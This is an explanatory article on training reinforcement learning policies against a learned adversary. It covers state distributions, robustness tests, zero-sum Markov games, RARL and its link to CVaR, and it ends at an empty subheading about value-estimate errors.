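# Training reinforcement learning policies against an adversary that drives them into low-value states

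## Rewards, values and the states a policy rarely visits

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers use it to train walking robots and game-playing programs. An agent trained this way can do very well in the conditions it trained in and still fail when an unexpected event, such as a shove or a worn motor, puts it in a situation it has rarely encountered. One remedy is to add a second agent to training, an adversary that is rewarded when the first does badly. This might help because of where an RL agent's experience comes from, which the example of a cart balancing a pole illustrates.

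Gymnasium, a widely used library of RL environments, includes *Cart Pole*, in which a pole is hinged to the top of a cart that runs along a frictionless track. The state, meaning everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, consists of four numbers: the cart's position, its velocity, the pole's angle, and the rate at which that angle is changing. At each step, the agent pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force and receives a reward of 1. An episode, meaning one attempt from start to finish, begins with all four numbers within 0.05 of zero, so the pole is almost upright and almost still. It ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed.

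A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. It is usually a neural network that takes in the state and puts out a probability for each action. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward once for every step of delay:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

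With γ = 0.99, a full episode of 500 steps has a return of about 99.3, and one that ends after five steps has a return of 4.9.

The value of a state is the return that a given policy can expect from that state onward:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid s_t = s\,]$$

The π in this definition stands for the policy, since the same state can have a high value under one policy and a low value under another. For example, if a pole leans 6 degrees to the right and is momentarily at rest, a policy that drives the cart to the right, back under the pole, can save it and go on collecting reward for hundreds of steps. A policy that keeps pushing the cart left drops the pole in about six steps.

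The agent has no direct access to these values, so many RL algorithms train a network to estimate them from experience and use the estimates to improve the policy. A state is low-value if the current policy's true expected return from it is low, even if the network wrongly estimates it to be high.

### A policy produces its own training data

An image classifier learns from a fixed collection of pictures. An RL agent usually has no such collection, because it learns from the states that its own actions lead to. The expected number of visits to a state s in one episode, η(s), makes the dependence explicit:

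$$\eta(s) = h(s) + \sum_{s'} \eta(s') \sum_a \pi(a \mid s')\, p(s \mid s', a)$$

Here h(s) is the probability that an episode starts in s, π(a | s′) is the probability that the policy takes action a in the preceding state s′, and p is the probability that this action leads to s. Dividing η(s) by the total number of visits to all states gives the policy's state distribution d(s), the share of its time it spends in each state. Because π appears in the equation, every change to the policy also changes the data it learns from next.

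To illustrate the size of the effect with invented but realistic numbers, suppose an untrained policy pushes at random and drops the pole after 20 steps. The last five steps, when the pole is already well into its fall, make up a quarter of the policy's experience. Later in training, the policy lasts the full 500 steps in 99 episodes out of 100, and the five steps before a fall make up only about one in 10,000 of all steps. The policy therefore gets most of its practice with a falling pole early in training, and almost none once it is skilled enough to benefit from it.

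The value estimates suffer too. When an algorithm fits them to the policy's own experience, the error it tries to reduce is roughly

$$\sum_s d(s)\,\big[V^\pi(s) - \hat V(s)\big]^2$$

where V̂ is the estimate. If the nearly fallen states have a share of one in 10,000, an error of 50 in all of them weighs no more than an error of 0.5 everywhere else. The network also uses the same weights for all states, so adjusting it to the common ones shifts its output for the rare ones, with little fresh data to pull it back.

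*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) shows what this can lead to in deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate the return that would follow each action and pick the action with the highest estimate. In one toy problem, a player on a slope earns more reward the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes too far. The DQN quickly learned to avoid the edge, but with further training it collapsed into always moving uphill and fell off. In the cart-and-pole task, where a perfect policy would never drop the pole, it settled into a constant rate of failures. Lipton and colleagues attribute this to forgetting: once the policy avoids the catastrophic states, they become a tiny share of the training data, even if the algorithm keeps all its past experience and samples from it evenly.

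They also tried the obvious fix of replaying the recorded catastrophes more often, but it did no better than the plain DQN. They succeeded by adding a second network that predicts how close a catastrophe is and penalizing the agent for getting near one. This teaches the agent to avoid catastrophes, but it is less obviously useful when somebody else has shoved the cart, because the agent then needs to have practiced recovering.

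*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) measured how bad an agent's decisions and value estimates become away from its usual path. The tests used Amidar, an Atari game in which the player earns points by tracing the line segments of a grid. When the researchers filled in a single segment before the start, the trained DQN collected about a tenth of its usual reward, even though it was at least as close to finishing the level as usual. In the worst of the altered games, the agent mostly stood still. Its value estimates for ordinary play had small errors in both directions, but for states off its own path they were always too high, so they gave no warning that the policy was doing badly there. Broader training helped, and an agent that began each training episode with 50 random actions earned almost twice as much reward in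 many of these tests.

### Rare states and low-value states

A policy can do well from states it rarely visits and badly from states it visits often. Suppose the cart is 1.5 units to the right of centre with the pole upright and still. A policy that keeps to the middle of the track hardly ever reaches this state, but it may well balance the pole from there for the rest of the episode. For the random policy, every state is low-value, including the upright state it starts from in each episode.

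In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained simulated bodies to move forward from a standard start in which the joint angles barely vary, then tested them from starts with the joints set at random over a much wider range. With standard training, the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, scored 2,118 from the widest range of starts, compared with 2,002 for a policy trained on those starts. Reda and colleagues think it coped with unfamiliar postures because its body is stable enough to settle into much the same positions from almost anywhere. An upright two-legged walker with standard training scored only 199 from moderately wide starts, compared with 1,792 for one trained on them.

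The distinction between rare and low-value states matters when deciding what to add to training. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces much of the difficulty of learning on real robots without manual resets to a range of visited states that is too narrow. It proposes a second controller that learns to push the system into under-explored states. An adversary that gains from the policy's losses looks for low-value states instead, so it has no incentive to seek an unfamiliar state that the policy already handles.

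A state s can have low value under the current policy for two reasons. The first is that V\*(s), the highest value any policy could achieve from s, is low, so no policy can do well there. The second is that V\*(s) is high but the current policy has not learned to handle the state. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) makes the same distinction for tasks with a goal to reach. A state can be a dead end for one policy, which has no chance of reaching the goal from it, or for every policy. In work on medical treatment, *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) defines dead ends as states where a bad outcome is certain whatever the doctors do, and "rescue" states as those where some sequence of right choices still leads to a good outcome. A policy that does not know those choices may still reach a bad outcome from a rescue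 state.

The cart and pole have both kinds. Lipton and colleagues observed that five steps before a failure, it is too late to correct course. Practice in those last five steps cannot improve the policy, because every action leads to the same fall, but practice somewhat earlier can. The Amidar agents, by contrast, failed largely because of what they had not learned. When Witty and colleagues trained agents directly on the altered games, the one trained with filled-in segments reached 77% of the normal reward, and the one trained with random starting positions reached 90%.

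Many bad situations are a mixture, and the results for the two-legged walker let us divide them roughly. The walker scored 2,459 from the standard start. The last column below, calculated from scores reported by Reda and colleagues, shows the share of the lost score that training on the wider starts recovered.

| Width of starts (1 = full range of the joints) | Score after standard training | Score after training on these starts | Share of the loss recovered |
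|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 644 | 2,359 | 94% |
| 0.5 | 199 | 1,792 | 70% |
| 0.7 | 61 | 1,256 | 50% |
| 1 | 10 | 585 | 23% |

Nearly all of the loss from mildly unusual postures came from a lack of practice, but most of the loss from the most extreme postures remained even after the policy trained on them. Longer training might have recovered more of it, because a policy that has to cope with every posture has more to learn. Still, the further a disturbance throws the walker, the less there is to gain from practising the recovery.

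### Robustness and four ways to test it

A policy is robust if it keeps a good return when the test differs from training. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts the aim in similar terms, as a policy that performs well even when the environment it ends up in deviates from the "nominal", or standard, one. A common formal version, which Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, adopt, replaces the single training environment P₀ with a set 𝒫 of possible environments and asks for the policy whose return J is best in the worst of them:

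$$\max_\pi \; \inf_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; J(\pi; P)$$

Robustness in this sense is relative to the set. A policy may be robust to gusts of wind but fail on ice. Robustness also comes in degrees. Chen and colleagues tested 20 algorithms under 220 kinds of disturbance and scored them on a scale where 0 and 100 are fixed reference returns for each task. Methods designed for robustness outscored ordinary ones by 10.3 points under the mildest disturbances, but their lead was smallest, at 5.1 points, under the strongest, where a user would most want it. Both groups' scores fell as the disturbances grew stronger.

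They sort disturbances into random, adversarial and parametric ones. Together with the undisturbed task this gives four kinds of test, which for the cart and pole would be:

- No disturbance. The cart and pole are the same as in ordinary training, and the test shows whether robustness has come at a price in normal conditions.
- Random disturbance. Pushes of random size and direction hit the cart, without regard to what they do to the pole.
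- A trained attacker. Another learned policy observes the state and chooses the pushes, within some limit on their force, so as to bring the pole down.
- Changed physics. The pole is longer or the track rougher than in training, and stays so for the whole episode.

*Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a collection of test environments, distinguishes disturbances to the agent's observations, to its actions, and to the environment itself. A disturbance to the environment can cause trouble without moving the agent into an unusual state. A push moves the cart into a different state, whereas a longer pole changes the value of familiar states. With the longer pole, the policy may fail to correct a lean that it could correct before, even though the four numbers describing the state are identical.

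Much of this training takes place in simulators, programs that calculate how a body moves from simplified equations of physics. As Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a simulated robot can fall without breaking anything, and current simulators run thousands of robots at once, faster than real time. But no simulator is exact. Gymnasium's track, for example, lacks the friction of a real one, and real joints flex and motors weaken as the battery drains. Aljalbout and colleagues call the difference between the simulated and real environments the reality gap, and the resulting difference in a policy's return the performance gap. Part of a policy's simulated return may even come from simulator errors it has learned to exploit. *Physical AI* (2026) adds two more gaps: training may leave out starting states and objects that the robot will meet, and a success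 in simulation may not count as one in reality. Any of these gaps grows once the policy is in control, since a slightly wrong push leaves the pole in a slightly unfamiliar state, where the next push is likely to be worse. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, a policy trained in an imperfect simulator can still transfer to the real machine if it is robust to the differences that remain.

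## The adversary as a second player in a zero-sum game

Adversarial training adds a second agent that acts on the same cart, pole or robot as the first. The protagonist is the agent whose policy the researchers want to make robust and use afterwards. The adversary exists only for training. At each step both observe the state s and choose an action at the same moment, a for the protagonist and b for the adversary. For the cart and pole, a could be a push on the cart and b a push on the pole. The next state depends on both:

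$$s_{t+1} \sim p(\,\cdot \mid s_t, a_t, b_t)$$

The protagonist receives a reward r and the adversary receives −r, so they are playing a zero-sum Markov game, also called a zero-sum stochastic game.

Let π be the protagonist's policy, ν the adversary's, and J(π, ν) the protagonist's expected return when the two meet. The protagonist's aim is the max-min objective:

$$\max_\pi \min_\nu J(\pi, \nu)$$

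For each protagonist policy, the inner part finds the adversary that lowers its return the most. The outer part then picks the policy whose lowest return is highest. This is a special case of the robust objective in the previous section, which maximizes return in the worst environment of a set. To the protagonist, an adversary with a fixed policy is part of the environment, so the set consists of every environment that some permitted adversary could create. If the adversary has only one action in each state, the set has one member and, as Littman points out in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, the game reduces to ordinary RL.

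A pair of policies (π\*, ν\*) is an equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing its own policy alone:

$$J(\pi, \nu^*) \;\le\; J(\pi^*, \nu^*) \;\le\; J(\pi^*, \nu) \quad \text{for all } \pi \text{ and } \nu$$

The right-hand inequality provides the robustness guarantee. If π\* earns 300 on average against ν\*, it earns at least 300 on average against every other adversary with the same powers, including one that pushes at random and one that never pushes. The guarantee does not cover an adversary that can push harder or in other places. A policy trained only for undisturbed conditions may also earn more than π\* in those conditions.

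The equilibrium policy may have to choose actions at random. Suppose the adversary pushes the pole left or right while the protagonist drives the cart left or right. The protagonist earns 10 for driving the same way as the push, 0 for driving left against a push to the right, and 4 for driving right against a push to the left. If it always drives left, the adversary can hold it to 0, and if it always drives right, the adversary can hold it to 4. If it drives left with probability 3/8 and right with probability 5/8, its expected reward is 6.25 whichever way the adversary pushes. An adversary that pushes left with probability 5/8 and right with probability 3/8 holds the protagonist's expected reward to 6.25, so these two policies form the equilibrium.

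Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953 and, according to *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, gave the first proof that two-player zero-sum stochastic games have an equilibrium. The version of this result that Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rely on in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* assumes finitely many states and actions. But a robot's joint angles and the strength of a push vary continuously, and a neural network of a given size can represent only some policies. Adversarial training of neural networks therefore aims for an equilibrium that this result does not guarantee.

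### From Markov games to robust control

In 1994 Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, brought these games into RL, along with an algorithm for learning to play them called minimax-Q. Ordinary Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows each action in each state. Minimax-Q keeps an estimate for each pair of actions, and computes the value of a state as

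$$V(s) = \max_{\pi(\cdot \mid s)} \, \min_b \, \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q(s, a, b)$$

This is the same calculation as in the pushing example, with learned estimates in place of the known payoffs.

Littman tested it on a two-player soccer game on a 4-by-5 grid. Each algorithm trained twice, for a million steps each time, once against an opponent that moved at random and once against another learner using the same algorithm. Littman then froze the four policies and trained a new challenger to beat each one. The table shows the share of completed games that each policy won.

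| Algorithm and training opponent | Against random moves | Against a hand-written policy | Against its trained challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, random opponent | 99.3% | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q, another learner | 99.3% | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning, random opponent | 99.4% | 26.1% | 0% |
| Q-learning, another learner | 99.5% | 76.3% | 0% |

A true max-min policy would break even against any challenger, since the game is fair. The minimax-Q policies did somewhat worse, and Littman concluded that they needed more training. The Q-learning policies never scored against their challengers, even though they had beaten the random player more than 99% of the time. This is mainly because Q-learning produces deterministic policies, and in this game a defender can always block a predictable attack.

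The Q-learning policy still did badly after practice against another learner. Minimax-Q did almost as well after practice against random moves as after practice against another learner, because its formula accounts for the worst case whatever the training opponent does. The adversarial methods in the rest of this section have no such formula and rely on the adversary to learn the worst case, so their results depend much more on how well it learns. In the later retrospective, Littman also reports a criticism of the soccer test, that an uncooperative opponent may let the learner see only a small part of the state space, and the learner may then play very badly elsewhere. An adversary can therefore narrow the range of states the protagonist experiences as well as widen it.

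The method's other root is H-infinity control, a branch of control engineering concerned with machines that differ from the engineer's model of them. If z is the machine's deviation from where it should be and w is a disturbance, the engineer looks for a controller that satisfies

$$\int z(t)^2\,dt \;\le\; \kappa^2 \int w(t)^2\,dt \quad \text{for every disturbance } w$$

With κ = 2, for example, the integral of the squared deviation is at most four times that of the squared disturbance. Measured by the square roots of these integrals, the deviation is at most twice the size of the disturbance. Finding such a controller is again a zero-sum game. The controller acts to make ∫(z² − κ²w²) dt small, and an imaginary opponent picks the disturbance that makes it large.

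Morimoto and Doya combined this game with RL in *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2000) because they were worried about errors in the model. They reasoned that a model error has the same effect as a disturbance, because it makes the real state depart from the predicted one. In their test task, a motor has to swing a 1 kg weight on a 1 m rod up to the top and hold it there. Friction aside, a 3 kg weight moves exactly as the 1 kg weight would if something cancelled two-thirds of the motor's torque at every moment. This disturbance depends on what the controller does, so it is very different from noise that is independent from one moment to the next. Morimoto and Doya therefore warn that the usual assumption of Gaussian noise may not hold for modelling errors.

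The small gain theorem from H-infinity theory guarantees that a controlled machine stays stable if the modelling error is small enough. The error turns deviations into disturbances, which the machine turns back into deviations. If the machine multiplies the size of its input by at most κ, and the error multiplies the size of its input by less than 1/κ, the deviations shrink with each pass around this loop.

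Morimoto and Doya's learning system had three parts: an actor that chose the motor's torque, a disturber that chose an opposing torque, and a critic that estimated the value of each state. The actor learned to maximise r + κ²w² and the disturber to minimise it, so the second term penalised the disturber for large torques. In a simplified linear version of the task, the learned value function matched the exact solution from control theory. In the full task, the robust controller trained with a 1 kg weight could also swing up a 3 kg weight with 30 times the friction. A standard RL controller failed at this, although it had needed fewer swings under the original conditions. The experiment used one pendulum and one changed setting, so it is more a demonstration than a test, but it shows the pattern that later work looks for, which is slightly worse performance in normal conditions and much better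 performance in changed ones. *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025) still uses this approach, setting up H-infinity control as a zero-sum game and training a quadrotor controller for it with deep RL.

### How RARL trains the two players

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) extended Morimoto and Doya's idea to deep neural networks and simulated walking bodies. Its method, RARL, became standard, and Wu and colleagues (2026) still call it a dominant paradigm.

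Pinto and colleagues wanted policies that could cope with both simulator errors and changed conditions, such as when a walker trained on carpet has to walk on ice. They considered it infeasible to train on variations of every parameter that might differ, such as mass or friction, so they proposed using extra forces to stand in for all of them. Higher friction, for instance, acts like an extra force at the point of contact, against the direction of motion.

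The equilibrium guarantee of the max-min objective covers any change in the physics that has exactly the same effect as a rule for applying forces that the adversary could have followed, even if nobody thought of that change during training. This requires an adversary that can push hard enough and in the right place. RARL's adversary for the hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, pushes only on the foot, whereas extra weight in the torso acts like a force on the torso. No push on the foot reproduces this exactly, so the guarantee does not strictly apply, and an experiment is needed to find out whether the robustness carries over.

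The range of possible forces is also far too large to try them all. Pinto and colleagues therefore let the adversary learn which ones do the most damage, and compare this to the practice of training an image classifier on the examples it finds hardest. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Give both policy networks random starting weights.
2. Freeze the adversary and let the two players run a batch of episodes. Record the states, the protagonist's actions and its rewards.
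3. Use this record to update the protagonist's policy towards higher returns. Repeat the collection and the update a set number of times.
4. Freeze the protagonist and let the two play new episodes. This time, record the adversary's actions, with the sign of each reward reversed, and update the adversary in the same way.
5. Return to the protagonist, and continue to alternate for a set number of iterations.

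Pinto and colleagues updated the policies with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an RL algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one step. Any other RL algorithm would also work. While one player is frozen, the other faces an ordinary environment, and the records it learns from do not include the opponent's actions. Neither player needs to know the equations of the physics.

Pinto and colleagues chose this procedure because the computation needed to solve for the equilibrium directly grows exponentially with the number of actions. They also argued for continuing to update the adversary, because a protagonist that always trains against the same one could learn little more than how to counter its particular behavior.

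The alternation only approximates the max-min objective, which requires the worst adversary for each protagonist policy. RARL's protagonist instead trains against the latest adversary, which has had a limited number of updates, made against a slightly older protagonist. There is no general proof that the two players converge, and later researchers found cases where they do not. Even so, the procedure has changed little. *UACER* (2025) still freezes one player while training the other, but it trains the adversary first in each iteration.

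### The link to the worst share of returns

Pinto and colleagues also describe the adversary's effect in statistical terms. A policy that maximises its average return over many versions of the physics may do badly in some of them. They propose to maximise the conditional value at risk (CVaR) instead, which is the mean over the worst share α of returns:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \mathbb{E}\,[\,G \mid G \le q_\alpha\,]$$

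Here q_α is the α-quantile of the return, so a share α of outcomes fall at or below it. If a policy runs for 240 episodes and α is 0.1, CVaR is the average return of the worst 24. CVaR equals the mean when α = 1 and approaches the worst case as α approaches 0.

*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) had already trained policies for this objective without an adversary. For the hopper, it randomizes the torso's mass, the ground friction, and the damping and inertia of the joints. In each round, it runs one episode with each of 240 randomized hoppers and updates the policy on only the worst tenth of the episodes. Doing this from the beginning made learning unstable, because the policy first needs some good episodes to learn from. EPOpt therefore used all the episodes for the first 100 of 200 rounds.

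The finished policies were tested on a grid of different hoppers. A policy trained on a single hopper with average parameters had a mean return of 1,710 and a 10th percentile, the return it exceeded in 90% of tests, of 414. Randomly varying the physics and training on all episodes raised the mean to 3,224 and the 10th percentile to 1,354. Training on only the worst tenth of those episodes lowered the mean slightly, to 3,063, but more than doubled the 10th percentile, to 2,848. Some of the robustness also extended to physics that had not varied in training. When all the training hoppers had the same torso mass, the policy still coped with a broad range of masses, though not as broad as when the mass had varied too.

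According to Pinto and colleagues, RARL reaches a similar result by a different method. Because the adversary tries to minimise the protagonist's return, the episodes they produce together come from the low-return end of the distribution. The limit on the adversary's force takes the place of α, and a higher limit corresponds to a smaller α. This intuition is helpful, but Pinto and colleagues do not prove it. A theorem about a different kind of adversary shows what a proof would need.

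Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) proved in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* that CVaR equals the expected result under the worst adversary of a certain type. This adversary changes the probabilities of events that were already possible, rather than applying forces. Its budget, B, is the most it can multiply the probability of any sequence of states over a whole episode. With B = 10, it does the most harm by making the worst tenth of episodes ten times as likely, which leaves no probability for any others. The protagonist's expected return is then the mean of the worst tenth, which is CVaR at α = 1/B. Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues (2021) turned this into a game between two learning agents in *ACReL*. They showed that the protagonist's equilibrium policy maximizes CVaR at α = 1/B if the networks can represent the optimal policies.

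RARL's adversary does not satisfy these conditions. It can push the protagonist into states that would never occur otherwise, which reweighting transition probabilities could not do. Its limit also applies to each push separately, so it can push with full force at every step. The equivalence with CVaR instead depends on a budget for the whole trajectory, as *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also notes. And if a simulator is deterministic, its physics has no probabilities for Chow and colleagues' adversary to change. For these reasons, no known formula converts a force limit in newtons into a value of α.

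*Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes the related criticism that RARL optimises only the expected return and does not model risk. Both players in Godbout and colleagues' game also optimise the expected return and still arrive at CVaR, so that objective is not itself the problem. RARL lacks a limit on the adversary that corresponds to a definite share of bad outcomes.

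### The 2017 experiments

Pinto and colleagues compared RARL with TRPO trained without an adversary on five tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The result of a training run depends heavily on its random seed, so they trained 50 policies with different seeds for each task. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 units. Training took 100 iterations for the pendulum and 500 for the other tasks, although each RARL iteration also included extra episodes for the adversary. The table shows the score of the best policy from each method, with one standard deviation, in tests without any disturbance.

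| Task | Where the adversary pushes | Baseline | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum, a pole on a cart | Centre of the pole | 1,000 ± 0 | 1,000 ± 0 |
| HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner | Torso and both feet | 5,093 ± 44 | 5,444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer, a chain of three links in a fluid | Centre of the body | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper, a one-legged jumper | Foot | 3,614 ± 2.2 | 3,590 ± 7.4 |
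| Walker2d, a two-legged walker | Both feet | 5,418 ± 87 | 5,854 ± 159 |

RARL's best score was 7% higher than the baseline's on HalfCheetah and 8% higher on Walker2d, but about 1% lower on Hopper and Swimmer. Its average score over the seeds was higher on all four tasks, and its results on Hopper varied much less between seeds. Part of RARL's advantage was therefore that it produced fewer bad policies, which the best scores do not reflect.

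It may be surprising that training under attack improves performance in calm conditions, where Morimoto and Doya's controller did slightly worse. The pushes may have made the protagonist explore, which kept it from settling early into a poor way of moving. If so, random pushes might have had the same effect.

To test the policies against a trained attacker, Pinto and colleagues froze each finished policy and trained a new adversary against it, as Littman had done with the soccer challengers. The RARL policies held up better than the baseline ones, as one would expect, because they had trained against similar adversaries and the baseline policies had trained without any.

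The tests with changed physics are more informative, because neither method's policies had trained under those conditions. Pinto and colleagues varied the mass of the pendulum and the torso mass of HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. They left out Swimmer, which such changes hardly affect. RARL's policies kept higher returns over the range of masses, even in Hopper, where the adversary had only pushed on the foot. In the three tasks with ground contact, changing the friction from its training value lowered the baseline's returns considerably and RARL's less. When both mass and friction changed in Hopper and HalfCheetah, RARL did better for most combinations. Later studies had trouble reproducing these benefits with a single adversary, so the results are first evidence for the method but not conclusive.

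Pinto and colleagues also looked at what the adversaries had learned. When the cart stood still and the pole was already leaning, the pendulum adversary pushed the pole further over. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up to stay under it and might run out of track. A push in the opposite direction would have done less harm, because the cart could have saved the pole by slowing down. The hopper's adversary pushed horizontally against its motion while it was in the air. When the foot was on the ground, the adversary applied forces that worked against gravity and reduced friction. Both adversaries matched their pushes to the state of the body, which random disturbances do only by chance.

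The experiments do not show, however, that this timing made the protagonist more robust. The baseline trained with no disturbance, which Pinto and colleagues describe as equivalent to training with an adversary of zero strength. RARL's protagonist was pushed during training, and the pushes came from an opponent that had learned where they would do harm. Separating the effects of these two differences would require a third group of policies, trained with random pushes of the same size in the same places. Rajeswaran and colleagues had made the corresponding comparison for EPOpt, where random variation alone raised the hopper's 10th percentile from 414 to 1,354, without the focus on bad cases. Without such a group for RARL, its advantage over the baseline could come largely, or even entirely, from training with pushes of any kind.

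## Why minimising reward leads to low-value states

An adversary that receives −r at every step does more than look for the push that costs the protagonist the most at once. It learns from whole returns, so everything that happens after a push counts as well. Against a given protagonist policy, its best disturbance in any state is the one that makes

$$r + \gamma V(s')$$

smallest on average. Here s′ is the state that follows, and V(s′) is its value to the protagonist while the adversary goes on disturbing it.

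Suppose γ = 0.9 and the protagonist earns 1 per step when nothing goes wrong. Push A cuts this step's reward to 0 but leads to a state worth 9. Push B leaves the reward at 1 and leads to a state worth 2.

| Push | Reward now | Value of next state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 9 | 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 |
| B, before practice | 1 | 2 | 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 |
| B, after practice | 1 | 8 | 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2 |

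The adversary chooses B, even though B does no immediate damage. It would choose A only if it discounted future reward heavily. With γ = 0.1, for example, A gives a discounted return of 0.9 and B gives 1.2.

Because the adversary keeps choosing B, the protagonist gets a lot of practice in the state that B leads to. Once the value of that state rises above about 7.9, A becomes the more damaging push and the adversary switches to it. The adversary's target therefore changes as the protagonist learns. By the time of the switch, the protagonist's worst-case outcome has improved from 2.8 to 8.1.

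Godbout and colleagues observed a similar trade in their game, where an agent crosses a grid containing lava. The adversary has a limited budget for changing the probabilities of the agent's moves. In one episode, it first made moves towards the goal more likely, which seemed to help the agent. When the route came closer to the lava, the adversary used the rest of its budget to move the agent right next to the lava.

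The formula has no term for how unfamiliar a state is. Suppose a third push leaves the reward at 1 and leads to a state the protagonist has never visited, but from which it would earn 8.5. The total is 8.65, so the adversary has no reason to choose this push, even if a better policy could earn 10 from the same state. Rare states with a high current value therefore stay unexplored. Adversaries that seek uncertain states could help the protagonist explore them.

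The case for adversarial training needs more than this formula. It rests on four premises:

1. Failures in deployment, meaning real use after training, happen in states that the policy has seldom practised.
2. The adversary reaches such states.
3. Practice there improves behaviour there without spoiling it elsewhere.
4. The states the adversary reaches resemble those that deployment will produce.

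### Failures in seldom-practised states

*Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, 2023) tested the first premise by letting one trained agent take over a simulated body from another in the middle of a run. The handover states came from the other agents' best episodes, so at least one policy could do well from each. Humanoids trained with PPO fell in 3.9% of ordinary tests, but in 81.6% of tests that began in another PPO agent's states. For soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that encourages exploration, the rates were 0.9% and 38.0%. Each agent had learned to balance in a particular posture and often fell while trying to return to it.

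The effect depends on the body. On the four-legged Ant, no algorithm failed more than 10% of the time after a handover. A stable body can make up for a lack of practice, as with the half-cheetah in the tests by Reda and colleagues.

Recent robot policies have the same weakness. *RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) started object-handling policies from states in which an earlier attempt had gone off course. On one platform, all six policies succeeded at least 85% of the time from standard starts, but none exceeded 64.4% from the off-course states. The policy with the highest success rate from standard starts, 98.8%, fell to 48.0%. The off-course rates partly reflect how the researchers chose the states, since they kept only those from which a group of reference policies succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time.

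Most of the failures on their second platform were recoverable. Four policies recovered from only 15–20% of the states taken from their own failed attempts, while other policies recovered from 58–70% of the same states. Many of these robot policies learned by imitating successful demonstrations, and RL may not leave exactly the same gaps. But demonstrations with few mistakes provide little data on how to recover, and so does an RL policy that makes few mistakes.

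Failures can also be so rare that ordinary training hardly includes them. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) studied a simulated humanoid that, after fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, fell about once in 110,000 episodes. At that rate, a test as long as the training would contain only two or three falls.

However, the premise does not cover every failure. A policy can fail even in familiar states if the physics change, for example if the pole on the cart is longer.

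### Whether the adversary finds them

A targeted search can find rare failures much faster than random testing. Uesato and colleagues trained a network on the failures of earlier, weaker versions of their humanoid to predict which starting postures would lead to a fall. For the typical agent, testing the postures the network rated most dangerous produced a fall after 33 episodes, compared with 110,000 for postures picked at random. This works only if the finished agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures.

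An adversary can also move the protagonist into difficult states itself. This is useful on real robots, where people can restore only a few starting positions by hand. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) warns that restarting only from convenient states can exclude the failures a policy needs to learn from.

Laux, Arenz and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Object Disentangling*, used an adversary to provide harder starts for a robot arm. The arm holds an S-shaped object entangled with an O-shaped one and has to pull it free without a collision. In each training episode, the adversary controls the arm for a fixed number of steps. The protagonist then takes over from wherever the arm has ended up and attempts the task without interference. For each state s′ that it reaches, the adversary receives the reward

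$$r_A = -\hat V_P(s')$$

where V̂_P is the protagonist's own estimate of the state's value. The two policies train in alternation, as in RARL.

Unlike RARL's adversary, this one ignores the immediate reward. In the example with pushes A and B, an adversary with a single step would compare only the values, 9 for A and 2 for B, and choose B. It would still choose B after practice raised B's value to 8, whereas RARL's adversary would switch to A.

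Laux and colleagues trained policies from four starting positions and tested them from four slightly different ones. In simulation, SAC without an adversary solved 17.0% of the tests, while nine settings of the adversarial version solved between 18.2% and 39.7%. On a real arm, the best of those settings solved 41.7% of the tests, compared with 10.0% for SAC alone. With five policies per method, the standard errors were 17 and 6 percentage points respectively, so the size of the gain on the real arm is uncertain.

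This experiment did not include random arm movements for comparison. Laux and colleagues call random shaking at the start of each episode a simpler way to vary the starts, but object that it usually needs knowledge of the task and does not target the policy's weak points. They did test a random adversary in a second task, where an agent must reach a goal in a maze. Every training episode begins near the goal, and the adversary has 100 steps to move the agent elsewhere. In tests starting from all over the maze, plain SAC succeeded 27% of the time, SAC with a random adversary 28%, and SAC with a trained adversary 51–59%, depending on the settings.

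In the maze, the adversary clearly reached states that a random walk did not. But the maze suits the adversary particularly well, because a random walk tends to stay near where it began. Laux and colleagues also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out states it can't recover from.

#### When the value estimate is wrong

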